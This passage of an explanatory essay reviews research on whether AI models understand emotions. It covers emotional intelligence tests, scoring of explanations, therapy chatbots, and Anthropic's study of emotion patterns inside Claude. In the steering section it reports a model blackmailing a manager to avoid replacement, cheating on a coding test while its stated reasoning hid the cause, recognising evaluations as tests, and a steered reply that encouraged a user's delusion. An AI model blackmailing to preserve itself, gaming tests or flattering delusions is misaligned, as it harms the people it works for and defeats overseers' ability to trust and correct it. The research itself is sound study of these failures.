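One reply is that human annotators would fail some of these checks too, because they also take shortcuts. Anglin and colleagues looked at 15 GoEmotions comments where GPT-5.4 disagreed with the human label for gratitude. Two were simple birthday wishes that the annotators had counted as gratitude, probably because of the friendly tone, and the model had not. Annotators also disagree with each other. Inoshita and colleagues found that all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of GoEmotions comments. Clear instructions help people as well. The researchers who rewrote an unclear political codebook more than doubled their own agreement.

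This reply defeats the common argument that a model understands nothing if it uses a shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann point out that rough methods can combine into a sound one. When a Claude model adds 36 and 59, one part estimates that the answer is near 92, another computes that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. A model might likewise use the word "panicking" as one clue among several, and the six sentences test whether the other clues can outweigh it.

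The reply still does not make a high score evidence of understanding. People who can explain something can usually do it too. Mancoridis and colleagues probably overstate how reliable that link is, but it exists, and experiments show that it can be much weaker in models. A comparison with people also has to use the same texts, so we can't say whether a model fails the six sentences more often than developers would until developers have taken the test.

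People's shortcuts also tend to differ from one person to the next. If one annotator mistakes a birthday wish for gratitude, two more careful colleagues can outvote them. Asking one model the same question forty times mostly repeats the same shortcuts, so a vote among its answers is less likely to correct a mistake.

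## Do psychological tests, explanations or a model's inner workings give better evidence?

A model can arrive at the right one-word label in many ways, including by shortcut, so some researchers have looked for evidence beyond labels. Psychologists have given models tests of emotional intelligence, computer scientists have compared models' explanations with those of experts, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic have measured what happens inside a model as it reads about emotional situations.

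### Emotional intelligence tests

Some tests of emotional intelligence have right and wrong answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot 365. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers compared the models' scores with the average scores that the tests' creators had published for people, most of them students.

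| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Basis for the right answers | Score from guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts' judgement | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | The emotion someone most likely feels | A theory of what causes each emotion | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 20% | 67% | 85% |
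| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts the test-taker would have | Research on good and bad ways of coping | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | What the test-taker would do about another person's emotion | A theory of conflict management | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| Average | | | 27% | 56% | 81% |

In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answers follow appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, such as whether they wanted it and who caused it. Relief is correct here because something unwanted has ended. Another question describes a person who reaches a goal through their own actions, which is close to a textbook definition of pride. A model trained on such definitions could answer it without being able to recognise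 pride in a real person.

A psychologist set each of these answers, directly or through a theory, so the score still measures agreement with experts. But as with professional exams, test writers can write each situation so that it has a best answer.

The human average on GECo Regulation questions can understate what people know about coping well. In one question, your boss complains that you neglected other work while finishing an important project, and you pick which two of four thoughts you would have. Accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and remembering the client's praise count as healthy. In the other two thoughts, you blame yourself or the boss. Each healthy thought earns half a point, so picking at random scores 50% on average. People scored 56%, but someone who knows which thoughts are healthy will still lose points by honestly reporting a tendency to blame themselves.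 A model has no boss and no habits of self-blame at work, so its answer probably shows which thoughts it associates with coping well, rather than a habit.

Some other doubts matter less. The models may have seen the first three tests in training, since their items can be downloaded. But the models covered about 72% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on the Regulation test, whose items are under copyright, compared with 71% to 81% on the three public tests. If memory explained most of their success, the gap should be larger. The published human scores may also be a little low. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the Management test to 97 adults recruited online, the average was 54% rather than the published 45%, still well below the models' 75%. The paper's very large effect sizes deserve less weight, because the calculation treats ten runs by each of six models as 60 separate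 test-takers.

The tests may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. Psychologists validate a test by checking that people who score high on it also do well on related measures. In the same study, people's scores on the original tests had an average correlation of 0.32 with another emotional intelligence test and 0.24 with a vocabulary test. These modest correlations are evidence that the scores reflect something beyond the tests themselves, but only for people. A person usually learns what to say to a crying colleague by dealing with upset people, while a model may have learned it from advice columns. To validate the tests for models, researchers would have to show that models with higher scores also handle real conversations better. Six models with average scores between 76% and 84% are too few and too similar to show this.

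Schlegel and colleagues cautiously conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions. They count this as cognitive empathy, which means working out what somebody feels rather than feeling it with them. They also suggest that people and models use the clues in the text in similar ways, because question difficulty for the two groups had a correlation of 0.46. That correlation could equally mean that some questions give their answers away. They acknowledge that real conversations are often ambiguous, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so the right answers may not hold in other cultures.

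### When ChatGPT writes the test

In the second half of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. The researchers first gave it the correct answers to the questions it had got wrong. They then asked for new situations, answer options and an answer key, and refined the prompt until the items had the right form. This is harder than choosing an answer, and it helps show whether a model can use emotion concepts as well as define them, because it has to turn a concept such as relief or pride into a situation that other people will recognise.

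ChatGPT-4 mostly wrote new situations instead of rewording the old ones. A group of 434 people rated how similar its 105 situations were to the originals, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar), and only 13 scored 5 or more against any original. One of the 13 described a woman whose favourite colleague had moved to another branch, which resembled an original about two office mates who lose touch.

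Another 467 people, divided among the five tests, then took both the original and the new version of their test. For STEM and STEU, they took the short forms.

| Test | Average score on the original | Average score on ChatGPT-4's version | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 69% | 93% | 0.35 |
| STEU, short form | 63% | 62% | 0.42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% | 0.27 |
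| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% | 0.74 |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% | 0.42 |
| All five | 62% | 63% | 0.46 |

According to the paper's summary, the new tests were as difficult as the old ones. This was true on average, but the STEM had become far too easy and the GEMOK much harder. Only the STEU kept its difficulty.

The scores also depend on an answer key that ChatGPT-4 wrote itself. On the new STEM, people nearly always chose the answer it had marked as right, so the situations evidently had a best answer that ordinary readers could find. On the new GEMOK, they chose the marked answer less than half the time, and in several questions only a few people did. Those questions may have been difficult, or the key may have been wrong. Having a panel of emotion researchers answer the new questions without seeing the key would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

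The new STEU was weak in a different way, because its questions hardly measured one shared ability. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a test's questions rank the people who take it, was 0.11, and test makers usually want at least 0.7. The original STEU reached only 0.41, however, and just one of the five original tests was above 0.7, so part of the problem is that the original tests are fairly imprecise too. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can draft a first pool of questions but can't replace testing the questions on people.

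The results still show that ChatGPT-4, a model from 2023, could write about emotions in new situations well enough for people to follow it much of the time. Models from late 2026 would probably do better on both halves of the study, but higher scores would not resolve the question of validity.

### Reasons that experts would accept

A doctor who reaches the right diagnosis because the patient "looked ill" deserves less trust than one who cites the fever and heart rate. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference in models. They first posted the study in November 2025, and the current version tests six models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models had to explain their answers on seven tasks in medicine, astronomy and psychology. One task was to name the emotion in 100 GoEmotions comments.

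For each task, Havaldar and colleagues made a list of criteria, meaning the facts and patterns that experts consider relevant. An OpenAI research tool drafted the lists from published literature, and specialists corrected them, leaving about 90% of the draft unchanged. The list for emotion covers whether the feeling is pleasant, how intense it is, and direct signs of emotion, along with signs of confusion, blame, praise and relief. A model, usually GPT-5-mini, then scored each explanation in four steps:

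1. It split the explanation into separate claims and merged any that repeated each other.
2. It rejected claims that the text did not support or that did not help to explain the answer. About 77% of claims passed.
3. It grouped the remaining claims by criterion and gave each group 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none.
4. It gave each claim the best score of any group it belonged to, and averaged over all the claims, including the rejected ones.

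Suppose a model labels "Great, the build broke again" as anger and gives four reasons: "again" shows a repeated setback, "great" is sarcastic, the message is negative, and the writer has a deadline. The first two might earn 1 each and the third, which is vague, 0.5. The message doesn't mention a deadline, so the fourth earns 0. The average score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.63.

When asked simply to answer and explain, the six models scored between 0.87 and 0.92 on emotion but only 0.36 to 0.56 on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Telling them to reason step by step made little difference to their emotion scores. Having them question themselves along the way lowered those scores for all six, in one case to 0.66.

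The high scores on emotion partly reflect broad criteria. Almost any sensible remark about a comment will mention whether it sounds pleasant or point to an emotional word, and either can match a criterion. A criterion for sepsis, such as being over 65, is much easier to miss. One model drafted the criteria, others wrote the explanations, and another scored them. Specialists reviewed between 10 and 20 examples per task and mostly agreed with the scores, and two other scoring models produced similar rankings at the top and bottom. But the detailed check of the pipeline covered only 35 explanations, five per task, and doctoral students in machine learning, whom the specialists had trained, carried it out.

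Havaldar and colleagues also found no consistent link between the scores and accuracy, so a model that gave expert-like reasons was not reliably more likely to be right. They interpret this as evidence that good reasoning and correct answers are separate abilities. For emotion, a simpler explanation may be that many GoEmotions labels are open to dispute, so a model can give a good reason for a reasonable label and still be marked wrong. The study also used 100 comments, so it could easily have missed a weak link.

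Even a perfect score would not show that the stated reason produced the label. A model could label a sarcastic message "anger" only because it contains the word "broke", and an explanation that mentions the sarcasm would earn the same score. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the answer, and Havaldar and colleagues treat faithfulness as separate from what their score measures. Doctoral students who rated ChatGPT's explanations of mental health posts were likewise judging how trustworthy the reasoning looked, not whether it led to the answer.

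Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the text, as in the tests for shortcuts, or by looking inside the model.

### Patterns inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity that correspond to particular emotions. They published their results in April 2026 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

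They began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have become clear. The pattern for "desperate" is the average activity over the desperate stories minus the average over all the emotions:

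pattern for an emotion = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all emotions

The subtraction removes what all the stories share, such as having characters and a plot. The researchers also removed the main kinds of variation in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly any new text activated each pattern.

A pattern built this way might respond only to emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues ran several checks, some of which resemble the use of altered sentences to expose shortcuts in a labelling test.

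- They wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. One user has lost a dog after 14 years and doesn't know what to do with its things, and another has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The matching pattern, "sad" or "desperate", responded strongly in each case.
- They changed one digit. In one message, a cheerful user has taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants more because all the pain has gone. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" pattern became much more active in the later layers. The early layers showed no clear difference.
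- They compared "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it. The early layers responded about equally to both, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had fallen almost to zero.
- They changed an earlier sentence and kept a later one. A couple is planning an anniversary party after a period that was either "really hard" or "really good". Although the words about the party were identical, the "happy" pattern was stronger in the later layers when things had been good.

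Matching words against a list of emotion words could not produce these results, because the Tylenol message has no frightening word in it and its writer says they feel great. Together, the checks are better evidence than a high score on a labelling test that a model takes the whole situation into account, since a labelling test may contain few such cases.

They also show why a pattern can differ from the correct label. The user who took 8,000 milligrams is happy, so a test of the writer's emotion would count "terrified" as wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the "terrified" pattern as the model's assessment of the situation. In general, the patterns follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the reply Claude is about to write can call for a different emotion from the one a person in the text feels.

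The arrangement of the patterns also resembles human ideas of emotion. They differ most along a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. Another scale, from calm to excited, correlates at 0.66. The researchers give this little weight because they expect that a much simpler program might arrange the words similarly.

### Changing the patterns

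A pattern of activity that appears when a model processes emotional text might not influence what the model does. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened individual patterns while Claude was working, a method called steering.

The researchers first asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while Claude read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been choosing an activity half the time against an equally rated one, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" strengthened and 15% with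 "hostile" strengthened.

The researchers then studied misconduct. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns from company messages that another system will replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. In another, it must write a program that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible, and it can cheat by writing code that works only for the kind of list in the tests.

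| Change to Claude's activity | Blackmails the manager | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the released version identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern made blackmail rarer, so the effects did not depend only on whether an emotion was positive or negative. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that emotion patterns are only one of many influences on such behaviour.

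In the coding task, Claude cheated every time when the researchers strengthened "desperate", but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Claude calmly noted that the test lists had a regular structure and that a formula would be faster. Anyone judging the model by its stated reasons would have missed the influence the researchers had introduced. When they weakened "calm" instead, the reasoning did become agitated, with capital letters and a question about whether to cheat.

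These experiments leave an important gap in the evidence that models understand emotion, because they changed what Claude preferred and did, not the emotion labels it gave to texts. Claude might have a pattern that tracks fear well and still label a particular comment based on one word. Researchers could test this by weakening the "afraid" pattern while the model labels a set of messages. If it stopped recognising fear in the message about shaking hands but still did so in the one with the word "panicking", the first label would have depended on the pattern and the second on the word. The results also come from one model, studied by its own developer, so they may not hold for GPT-6 Luna or for the small open models in many labelling studies.

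The patterns also don't show that Claude feels anything, as the researchers say explicitly. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles how a person acts under the influence of an emotion and that depends on patterns like these. They compare the model to an author writing a character, who needs a good idea of desperation to predict what a desperate character will do but doesn't need to be desperate. The evidence fits that comparison fairly well. The same patterns respond to the user, to Claude's own replies and to characters in stories. The researchers also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though they don't rule out that the model keeps track of one in some other way.

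### Recognising a feeling and acting on it

One of the steering experiments shows that a warm response to a feeling can be a bad one. A user writes that their paintings predict the future and that they are scared to paint disasters. Claude normally replies that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety. When researchers strengthened the "loving" pattern, Claude told the user that they might be painting "with extraordinary intuition". That reply tries to soothe the user's fear, but it also encourages a delusion.

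A therapist has to decide when to comfort a client and when to question what the client believes. For comforting, earlier research suggested that models write better single empathetic replies than human counsellors do, but few researchers had looked at whole sessions, according to *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024). One study found that conversations with a model were indistinguishable from conversations with a therapist, but it examined only active listening, one of many skills a therapist needs, according to *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025).

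Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues tested whole sessions in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate problems, such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations, each talked for 30 minutes with a chatbot offering cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A second model monitored the conversation and signalled when the chatbot should move from getting to know the student to analysing the problem, trying a technique and finishing. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum score of 66. A score of 40 is considered competent.

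The chatbot averaged 38.1 points and reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human therapists averaged 40.3 in earlier studies that used the same scale, so many of their sessions probably scored below 40 too. The chatbot was better than the therapists at general skills, such as showing empathy and making the student feel understood, but worse at skills specific to CBT. It often failed to find the belief behind a student's problem, lead the student to an insight, or adapt a technique to the student.

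These are the skills that depend most on understanding one particular person. One student who is afraid of presentations may expect to forget the words, while another may believe that one mistake will prove they don't belong at university. A model can correctly label both messages "fear" and reply kindly, but the students need different help, and the therapist has to ask to find out which fear each one has.

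The comparison with human therapists is rough. Across all the human studies, the chatbot was about 0.3 standard deviations behind. Against the six studies that the researchers rated highest for quality, the gap was under 0.1 and not statistically significant. Against five of medium quality, the chatbot was about half a standard deviation ahead, so its overall deficit must come from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest. The human therapists had different clients, the raters knew they were rating a chatbot, and the scale is meant for recordings in which raters can hear a tone of voice. Herbener told Dolan that chatbots may also need a different scale, because this one was not designed to detect agreeing too readily with clients.

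*Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that Sebastian Acevedo and colleagues compared a human therapist with ChatGPT at text-based CBT, and that the human consistently scored higher. The ChatGPT model tested is now old, and the ratings concern how well each delivered the therapy, not whether clients improved.

The most recent evidence on client outcomes is more favourable. In October 2026, Stockholm University's *AI or human?* described an online CBT programme for social anxiety in which participants received feedback from either a person or an AI system. Participants expected to improve more with a human therapist, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. Because the treatment in this kind of programme is largely set in advance, the person or system giving feedback probably has less need to work out what causes each client's fear. That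 may be why a model can support such a programme well but still struggle to run a session of its own.
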